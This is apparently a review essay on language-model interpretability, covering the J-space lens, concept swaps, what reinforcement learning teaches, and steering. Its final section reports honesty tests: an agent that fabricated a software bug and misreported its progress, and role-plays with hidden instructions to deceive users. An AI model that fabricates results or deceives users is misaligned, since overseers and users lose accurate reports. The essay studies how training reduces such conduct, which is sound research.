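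Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't predict whether an arbitrary new task will need the J-space. They call tasks that don't need it "automatic", but these include noticing a change of language in a text, which many people would have to pay attention to do. They suggest that "automatic" could be defined, for language models, as not needing the J-space. That would make it true by definition that automatic tasks can do without the J-space, but would leave open which tasks are automatic.

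### One concept in many calculations

If the J-space makes a concept available for general use, a single swap of one concept for another should change the answers to many different questions. After "China" replaced "France", the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent.

The full test covered 16 such relations, four each for countries, months, animals and number words. The swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%) at normal strength and in 101 (53%) at double strength. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none of 48 for number words. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space.

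The result for number words seems to conflict with the line-length experiment. Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations: the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may encode them in a way that doesn't line up with the vectors for number words. Another of their examples suggests that it matters where the number comes from. Sonnet had to calculate

(4 + 17) × 2 + 7 = 49

without writing any steps. Swapping the 4 or the 17, which it could read in the problem, had almost no effect. But when the researchers replaced the intermediate result 21 with 63, the model's likeliest answer became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. When they replaced 42 with 63 instead, it became 70, which is 63 + 7. The same inserted number led to different answers because the model had different steps left to carry out.

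Many questions also depend on a hidden intermediate concept, like "spider". On 50 questions of this kind, swapping that concept for a random alternative from the same category led the model to give the answer that fit the new concept in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The vector for "spider" might already contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would be changing the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer itself. The concept swaps took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had worked out the answer.

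### A small part with a large effect

Most of what a model encodes about a concept lies outside the J-space. To measure this, the researchers recorded Sonnet's activations when it was asked to talk about a concept and subtracted the average activations for other concepts. The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance of what remained.

They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the J-space parts of two concepts brought the swapped-in concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remaining parts did so in only 5%, and this effect disappeared when the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed.

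This result follows partly from the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output. The researchers also rescaled both parts to the same size before using them. The J-space part holds 6% to 7% of the variance, so it would normally be only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The comparison therefore shows which directions matter most for their size, not that the small part has more effect than the large one in ordinary use.

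The corresponding result for hidden intermediate concepts is more surprising, because the lens was not designed to find steps in reasoning. On 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, which dropped to 6% when the relevant J-space values were held fixed. Much of the remainder's influence therefore seems to pass through the J-space at a later layer.

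### How much fits at once

At a typical token, about 25 lens vectors are active at above-chance levels, and together they account for less than 10% of the variance in the activations. Several vectors may belong to one idea, as "whale", "fish" and "ocean" do just after the word "shark", so the model can't necessarily work with 25 separate ideas.

Lists of words give a better estimate of how much the J-space holds at once. As the model read a list of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read were in the J-space at any time across all the middle layers, with one or two in a single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, nearly the whole list was present after the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet, so it was apparently encoding the category. When the list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the J-space within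 a few words.

Dehaene and colleagues compare these figures with estimates that human working memory holds three or four items, and think the method probably inflated the figure of 25. An important difference is that a language model can look back at any earlier token, while a person may have forgotten what was there.

Calculation seems to use more capacity than holding an idea. When the model had to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the fruits and the answer rarely appeared at the same token. The answer reached the top five in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when arithmetic was the only extra task. With limits like these, a model presumably can't make every concept it knows available at once, so it still has to select among them.

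### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every token in a band of middle layers. They kept the vectors for the words the model was most likely to write next, to disrupt its reasoning more than its output. Most predictions of ordinary text changed little, but accuracy on questions with a hidden intermediate step fell almost to zero when the band was wide.

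They repeated this with 14 tasks. Sonnet could still answer multiple-choice exam questions, find the odd one out, extract answers from a passage, and judge whether a review was positive or a sentence was grammatical. But it scored well below an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, translating and writing sonnets.

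Exam questions and trivia both test general knowledge, but the exam supplies the possible answers, while trivia requires the model to produce one. Similarly, we sometimes can't recall an acquaintance's name but recognise it at once in a list. However, some of the difference in the model's results may come from the form of the tests, because a multiple-choice answer takes only one token and can be right by luck, whereas a longer answer gives a damaged model more chances to go wrong.

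The model's accuracy on school maths problems held up much better when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer immediately. The researchers attribute this to writing moving intermediate results out of the J-space and onto the page. To solve the sum above without writing anything down, the model has to carry 21 and then 42 from one layer to the next. If it writes "4 + 17 = 21", it can reread the 21 in the text whenever it needs it. So a model may score higher with a chain of thought because it executes the same method better.

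### Questions, mentions and chosen strategies

The question a model has to answer affects what enters the J-space, even when the text is the same. In one test, Sonnet read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When the question before the passage asked for the next word, Sonnet supplied a suitable adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When the question asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" or a related word appeared at three tokens of the passage.

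Waldis and colleagues found that instructions hardly change how a model encodes a text and mostly affect how it produces an answer. This can still be consistent with the result above if a question changes only a small part of the encoding. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence for this when they told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was written in Python. "Python" became much more prominent in the lens, but the reading of a probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, barely changed. Real Python code changed that reading a great deal.

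Merely mentioning a concept can also bring it into the J-space. When the model copied an unrelated sentence, a concept named in the prompt appeared in the lens on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on the concept increased this only modestly. Telling the model not to think about the concept left it about as prominent as merely mentioning it did, while calling it irrelevant to the task made it less prominent. These results suggest one way that distracting remarks, like those Pellegrino and Mauro added to their disguised problems, could hurt performance, though nobody has looked inside a model for that effect.

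A concept in the J-space can also help a model avoid an obvious answer. In one task, the model read a sentence that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name a country that the sentence was not about. Removing "France" from the earlier middle layers made the model name France about five times as often, but hardly affected its ability to name France when that was the right answer. The model seems to need the concept in those layers to rule out France as an answer.

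The study's closest example to selecting a method involves two strategies. The model saw a series of choices between A and B, ending in A. The prompt said that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad, and told it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. The prompt named both strategies, but only the appropriate one was prominent in the lens. Swapping the two reversed the model's choice in both directions. In this example, then, the J-space contained a decision about what to do, and that decision controlled the answer.

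These experiments mostly test cued use, where the prompt points to the information the model needs. The line-length questions ask about the count, the language questions refer to the language, and the prompt about A and B lists both strategies. The hotel riddle is different because nothing in it mentions accounts. The experiments show that a question can bring information into general use, but not how a model would find a helpful concept without such a cue. To test this, researchers could give a model the disguised car sequencing problem, check whether the familiar problem appears in the lens only after a hint, and then insert the familiar problem's representation without giving the hint.

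### What the lens misses, and attempts to repeat the results

A lens vector exists only for words that form a single token. "Photosynthesis" shows up as the fragment "phot", and "constraint problem" would at best appear as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues extended the method to longer words by averaging activations over passages that lead up to each word. This let them swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But this version sometimes skips the intermediate steps and shows the final answer too early.

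The lens also produces a list that doesn't show how its items are related, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight". The content vectors in the first stage of MAC/FAC have the same weakness. This weakness matters for studying how a model represents a problem, because two representations can involve the same objects and differ only in the relations between them.

Some lists make no sense to a human reader, and the early layers may contain usable concepts that the lens can't detect. Gurnee and colleagues can show that a question affects whether information enters the J-space, but they don't know the mechanism.

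All their main results come from Claude models, and Anthropic has since released newer ones. Anthropic has also released code and an online demonstration for models with downloadable weights, so others can test the method. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) reports an early attempt with two collaborators to do so on one such model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of language models, and wrote the review at Anthropic's request.

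The replication had mixed results. Swaps had a weak positive effect on what Qwen reported, and telling it to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well. An experiment with several languages also succeeded. But on questions with a hidden intermediate step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, with closely related pairs such as France and Paris. The experiments on arithmetic and on planning rhymes may have failed because the experimenters made mistakes or because the model was weaker. Nanda does not report repeating the line-length or Spanish-passage experiments.

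Nanda is nevertheless convinced that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives useful but imperfect access to it. Nanda is less sure about the finer claims about its structure and whether they hold for other models.

Experiments on Qwen also produced a preliminary finding about spontaneous interpretation. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and these tended to appear in the lens when a sentence was ambiguous. One such sentence was "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Qwen normally recognised the pun, but when the researchers pushed its activations away from those phrases, it praised the nutritional value of eggs. The same change made it less likely to continue a poem in rhyme or to answer wordplay with wordplay. Nobody had told Qwen that the egg sentence had two meanings, so it may have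 been looking for the right reading without being prompted to. But the researchers chose the prompts by hand, and removing the phrases from the activations, instead of pushing against them, had little effect.

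## How training teaches a model when to use what it knows

A reasoning model usually solves far more problems than the base model it was trained from. The training may be reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and rewarded attempts become more likely, or distillation, in which it learns to imitate solutions written by another, usually stronger, model. Either method could teach the model new ways to reason, or just teach it when to use the ways it already had.

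Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to separate these possibilities by building hybrids. In a hybrid, the base model writes the text and the reasoning model decides when to take a particular kind of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They built each hybrid in three stages:

1. They averaged the reasoning model's activations over each sentence of its chains of thought. A small network then learned to sort the sentences into between 5 and 15 categories, and a language model described each category from examples.
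2. They ran the reasoning model's text through the base model and found the places where the two models preferred different next tokens. For each category, they learned a vector that, when added to the base model's activations at those places, made the reasoning model's token more likely.
3. On a new problem, the hybrid writes the next token directly if both models prefer the same one. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activations.

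The result is the share of the performance gap that the hybrid closes:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base model) / (reasoning model − base model)

The table gives results for six of the nine pairs of models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model correct | Hybrid correct | Reasoning model correct | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
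| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three maths benchmarks, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for distilled models, but their results give that figure only if QwQ-32B is included. The average for the four models trained only by distillation is about 8%.

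The 76% is partly due to small models that had only a small gap to close. For ORZ-0.5B, the hybrid closed 8.9 points of a 9.3-point gap, while for the two largest models it closed only about half the gap on the harder benchmarks. The clearest comparison is between ORZ-32B and R1-Distill-32B, because they started from the same base model and reached similar scores, yet the hybrid recovered four times as much of the gap for ORZ-32B as for R1-Distill-32B.

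### How much of the gain is timing?

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already carry out, while distillation also changes the steps themselves. Their control experiments support part of this conclusion. For two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 77% of the gap on average, but only 20% to 28% when they used a random category each time. With random vectors, the hybrids performed worse than the base models.

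But the hybrid gets its timing from the reasoning model, which processes the same text. If the reasoning model triggers a check just after the base model makes a mistake, it may have detected an error that the base model might miss. So choosing the right time can require a good deal of ability. The learned vectors are also trained to predict the reasoning model's words, and Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figures for distillation could mean that this method failed to find suitable vectors.

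The categories were also biased towards mathematics, and all three benchmarks are mathematical. Deciding to check a result is different from choosing a representation, such as treating a story as a ledger, so a model could get much better at timing its checks without getting better at choosing representations.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested the role of timing more directly. They used 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American school math competition. Reinforcement learning had raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on these problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They built a hybrid in which the base model generates the text, but wherever the two models rank different tokens highest, the hybrid uses the trained model's token.

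| What the base model received | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% |
| The opening word "Alright" | 13.2% |
| "Alright", and its own preferred token wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% |
| The trained model's token wherever they disagreed | 18.4% |
| "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |

When the base model took about 4% of its tokens from the trained model, it achieved 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. That is still about 250 tokens in a typical solution, which had more than 6,000. Knowing only where the models disagreed helped much less than having the trained model's choices. In a sample of successful solutions, three-quarters of the replacements changed ordinary wording, and 2% changed numbers, which could directly correct an error in carrying out the solution. The trained model also writes "Wait" far more often than the base model, but inserting the word by rule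 made performance worse, presumably because it interrupted reasoning that was going well.

On easier problems, the opening words can matter much more. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made the base model Olmo-3-7B begin its answers with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". Its MATH-500 score rose from 42% to 78%, while a version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. In their own training run, reinforcement learning raised the probability of this opening from 14% to 65%.

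"Okay" helps Olmo because of how often reasoning followed it in training. The word began 83% of the artificially generated reasoning examples in a late stage of training. When Wang and colleagues repeated part of that training with "okay" replaced by "chicken", starting with "Chicken" raised accuracy to 37.2%, compared with 2.4% when the model was trained without the replacement. In the original model, "Okay" helped at the start of the first or second paragraph but lowered accuracy when it came later.

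This is strong evidence that Olmo could already do the reasoning but often didn't start it. Some of the gain may have come from checking, which can correct mistakes in execution, rather than from selecting a better method. Phrases about checking appeared in 97% of the answers that began with "Okay", compared with 5% of those that began with "To". The effect also depends on the model, since none of the openings Wang and colleagues tried worked for Llama-3.1-8B.

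### New abilities or more frequent successes

These experiments are part of a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or draws out existing ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models by giving them many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, it succeeds at least once in *k* independent attempts with probability

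1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem in only 1% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Many attempts can therefore reveal an ability that a single attempt would usually miss.

Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models with one attempt at each, but fewer with tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The researchers read the base model's successful solutions to 25 school maths problems that it rarely solved. For 24 of them, at least one solution had correct reasoning, so the successes weren't just lucky guesses. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, while distillation can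 add new ones.

A later, smaller test had a similar result. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model seemed to solve only after training. The base model solved all of them at least once in 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. But another training run, which continued for 2,000 more steps after progress seemed to have stopped, raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. The paper describes this gain as a modest improvement in reasoning.

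Other results are harder to explain as the base model's existing solutions becoming more frequent. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that works with images and text navigated mazes. The base model solved none of the mazes with at least two turns, even with 512 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved about 10% of those with two turns. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a graded sequence of training problems can also take a model beyond what its base model can do.

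Even when training enables a model to solve a problem it never solved before, the model may have just become better at familiar steps rather than gained a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that a long solution succeeds only if every step does. Suppose a problem has five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will solve the problem in 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of attempts and will probably fail 128 times in a row. If training raises the rate for each step to 80%, it will solve the problem 33% of the time. Training may also teach models to combine skills they already have, a possibility that *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) attributes to earlier experiments.

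Zhang and colleagues found that a base model can use a trained model's choices while losing less variety in its answers than the trained model does. With 256 attempts, this hybrid solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The hybrid's lead over the base model could be due to chance.

The success rate over repeated attempts isn't enough to tell whether a model struggles to select the right method or to execute it. A model that succeeds only 1% of the time may rarely think of the right method, or it may nearly always make a mistake in using it. Reinforcement learning would raise the score by fixing either problem.

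### Facts a model can recite but not reason with

Training can also give a model knowledge that it cannot yet use. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught models facts from medicine and academic publishing by fine-tuning them, or training existing models further on a small set of texts. For example, a model learned that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. It then had to say which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo.

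Dai and colleagues measured an accuracy gap and a delay:

accuracy gap = accuracy at recalling the facts − accuracy at using them, both at the end of training

delay = time until the model can use the facts − time until it can recall them

The researchers measured training time in epochs, or passes through the training material. In each run, a model learned only the facts it needed for one question. The table compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, a lighter method that trains a small set of added weights.

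| Model and method | Epochs until recall | Epochs until use | Delay | Questions answered after 30 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, LoRA | 10.9 | 16.9 | 6.0 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, full | 2.5 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 61% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | 10.4 | 15.0 | 4.6 | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, full | 2.4 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 32% |

The models recalled all the facts by the end, so the accuracy gap was between 39 and 70 points. The delays understate the problem because they leave out every run in which the model never learned to use the facts reliably, which was probably most of the runs for three of the four rows.

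Larger models did only slightly better. When Dai and colleagues taught 1,000 facts at once, Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters answered 10.2%, 12.6% and 18.2% of the two-step questions correctly. Accuracy also stayed low whether a model learned 100 facts or 10,000.

Dai and colleagues propose that fine-tuning stores facts in the wrong layers of the network for combining them. The model can answer a direct question using information in its early or late layers, but it needs the middle layers to combine two facts. Once it can recall the facts, its training error is close to zero, so further training does little to move the information to the middle layers.

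To test this, the researchers copied the activations for an entity in the question, such as "embryo", from one layer to another and let the model continue. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on two-step questions from 11.4% to 54.2% without giving it any new information. However, they counted a question as solved if copying between any pair of layers produced the right answer, which gave this 36-layer model up to 1,296 chances per question. Copying activations from an unrelated question raised accuracy to only 18.4%, but that test allowed just 36 chances.

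Changing the training gives better evidence, because it doesn't require a separate search for each question. Dai and colleagues trained the middle layer's activations for an entity to resemble those of a later layer. Accuracy rose from 9.6% to 18.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.2% to 15.7% for Llama-3.2-3B, with little or no loss of recall. Applying the same change to the tokens just before the entity did not help. The location of the information therefore seems to matter, but both models still failed on more than 80% of the questions after this training.

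Letting Qwen2.5-3B reason in writing also raised its accuracy, from 11.4% to 28.8%. Once the model writes down IGFBP3, the second step becomes a direct question about that gene. Its failure without written reasoning is one of access more than selection, because the question already specifies which relations to look up. An access table would list the fact about mecasermin under "asked about IGFBP3" but not under "asked about genes expressed in the embryo".

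### Training with concepts

People can make a concept easier to recall by comparing two examples of it. In *CORE*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o could usually explain the concept behind a textbook exercise it had just got wrong. They then tried to teach language models to use mathematical concepts by showing the models the relevant concept when they failed.

One study used a language model to write quiz questions about each of 236 short concept explanations from a Chinese algebra textbook, then trained Qwen2-Math-7B in three ways. The simplest was ordinary reinforcement learning on the quizzes. This gives the model nothing to learn from when all its attempts at a question are wrong, since no attempt is better than another. In the "replacement" version, when every attempt failed, the model tried again given the explanation, and the new attempts replaced some of the failed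 ones. In the "imitation" version, the model learned to predict, without seeing the explanation, what it would have written after seeing it.

None of the models saw the explanations during the final test. The scores below count the most common of 21 answers to each question.

| Training | Textbook exercises | TheoremQA | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 34.6% | 69.1% | 28.7% |
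| Imitating worked answers | 45.0% | 44.2% | 59.4% | 19.7% |
| Quizzes only | 50.7% | 40.4% | 71.1% | 33.9% |
| Quizzes with replacement | 52.1% | 42.3% | 71.4% | 34.5% |
| Quizzes with imitation | 55.7% | 44.2% | 70.5% | 32.9% |

The textbook test has only 140 questions, so the best version's gain of 9.3 points is 13 more correct answers. On MATH and OlympiadBench, the quizzes alone produced nearly all the improvement. The replacement version raised three other models' average scores by less than one point.

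Gao and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to better selection and application of concepts. They read the solutions to 19 exercises that both versions with explanations solved but the original model or the quiz-only version missed. For 10 of these exercises, both solutions used the right concept and showed no sign of guessing. The other nine were mixed. But correct solutions often mention the right concept, so we would also need to know how often the failed solutions mentioned it.

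One of their examples suggests better execution rather than better selection. The quiz-only model still got a question wrong after a prompt named the concept, while the imitation version solved it without a prompt. The quiz-only model's problem was therefore probably not a failure to think of the concept. Another test gives better evidence of selection. When the researchers put explanations of one to three irrelevant concepts before each question, the versions trained with explanations lost less accuracy than the others.

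### Steering between recall and reasoning

A broader choice is whether to answer from memory or work something out. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for this distinction in four base models. They had GPT-4o rate how much reasoning each question in a large exam benchmark needed, then subtracted each model's average activations for recall questions from those for reasoning questions. Adding the resulting vector to a model's activations while it answers should push it towards reasoning, and subtracting the vector should push it towards recall. Neither requires further training.

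Pushing Gemma2-9B towards reasoning raised its accuracy on the exam's reasoning questions from 29.2% to 44.7%, and pushing it towards recall raised its accuracy on the recall questions from 37.5% to 50.1%. The gains on school maths problems were smaller, between 0.8 and 4.1 points across the four models.

The study's best evidence about selection comes from 184 questions that Llama3-8B had answered wrongly, with its activations on the wrong side of the divide. In one, a sound wave travels through air at speed *v*, and the model had to give the speed of a wave with four times the frequency. It tried to calculate the answer and got *v*/4. When pushed towards recall, it wrote that the speed of sound doesn't depend on frequency and answered *v*. The model seems to have had the knowledge but used the wrong approach.

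Steering raised accuracy over the whole set from 0% to 21%. The model had got every question wrong, so changing its answers couldn't lower its accuracy, and random answers would get about a tenth of these multiple-choice questions right. Comparing the result with random vectors of the same size would help show how much of the gain depended on the steering vector's direction.

The model also didn't make the better choice itself. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o's rating or the type of benchmark to set the direction of each push, so the push was much like a hint. The gains on school maths could also come from the model more carefully carrying out calculations it had already begun.

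### Training on what a model would say if interrupted

The third method is meant to make a model think of ethical principles in situations where nobody mentions them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls it counterfactual reflection training. The idea is that a model reasons largely with concepts it is ready to talk about, so teaching it what to say about a situation should also change how it silently reasons in that situation.

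The researchers gave 10,000 tasks to Claude Haiku 4.5 and stopped each one at a random point. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and had the model write a short reflection, using principles from the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. They then trained the model to write the same reflection without those principles in the prompt. They didn't train it on how to continue the task.

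In the tests, nobody asked the model to reflect. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and then created one itself by editing the code. Claude had to continue as the agent and summarise its progress. On a scale from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The other test used 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive the user, such as exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. The average deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, mostly because the model more often refused and told the user about the instruction.

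After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more prominent in the J-space, the part of the activations tied to words the model is disposed to say. Removing the directions for such words raised the trained model's dishonesty score on the fabricated bugs from 0.07 to 0.22, almost its level before training, while the untrained model's score stayed at 0.25. In the role-plays, removing them raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the trained model's increase probably had nothing to do with the training.

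Of the three methods, this one has the strongest evidence for better selection. Admitting that a bug is fake takes no special skill, so better execution probably doesn't explain the improvement. The training never showed the model a finished honest report, and much of the benefit depended on the concepts that training had brought into the J-space. But the reflections often explained why a particular action was deceptive, so they may have made the model more willing to be honest as well as more likely to think of honesty.

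Every situation in both tests also has something to disclose. Like the car-wash questions, these tests should be paired with cases that need a different answer, such as transcripts in which the agent found a real bug.
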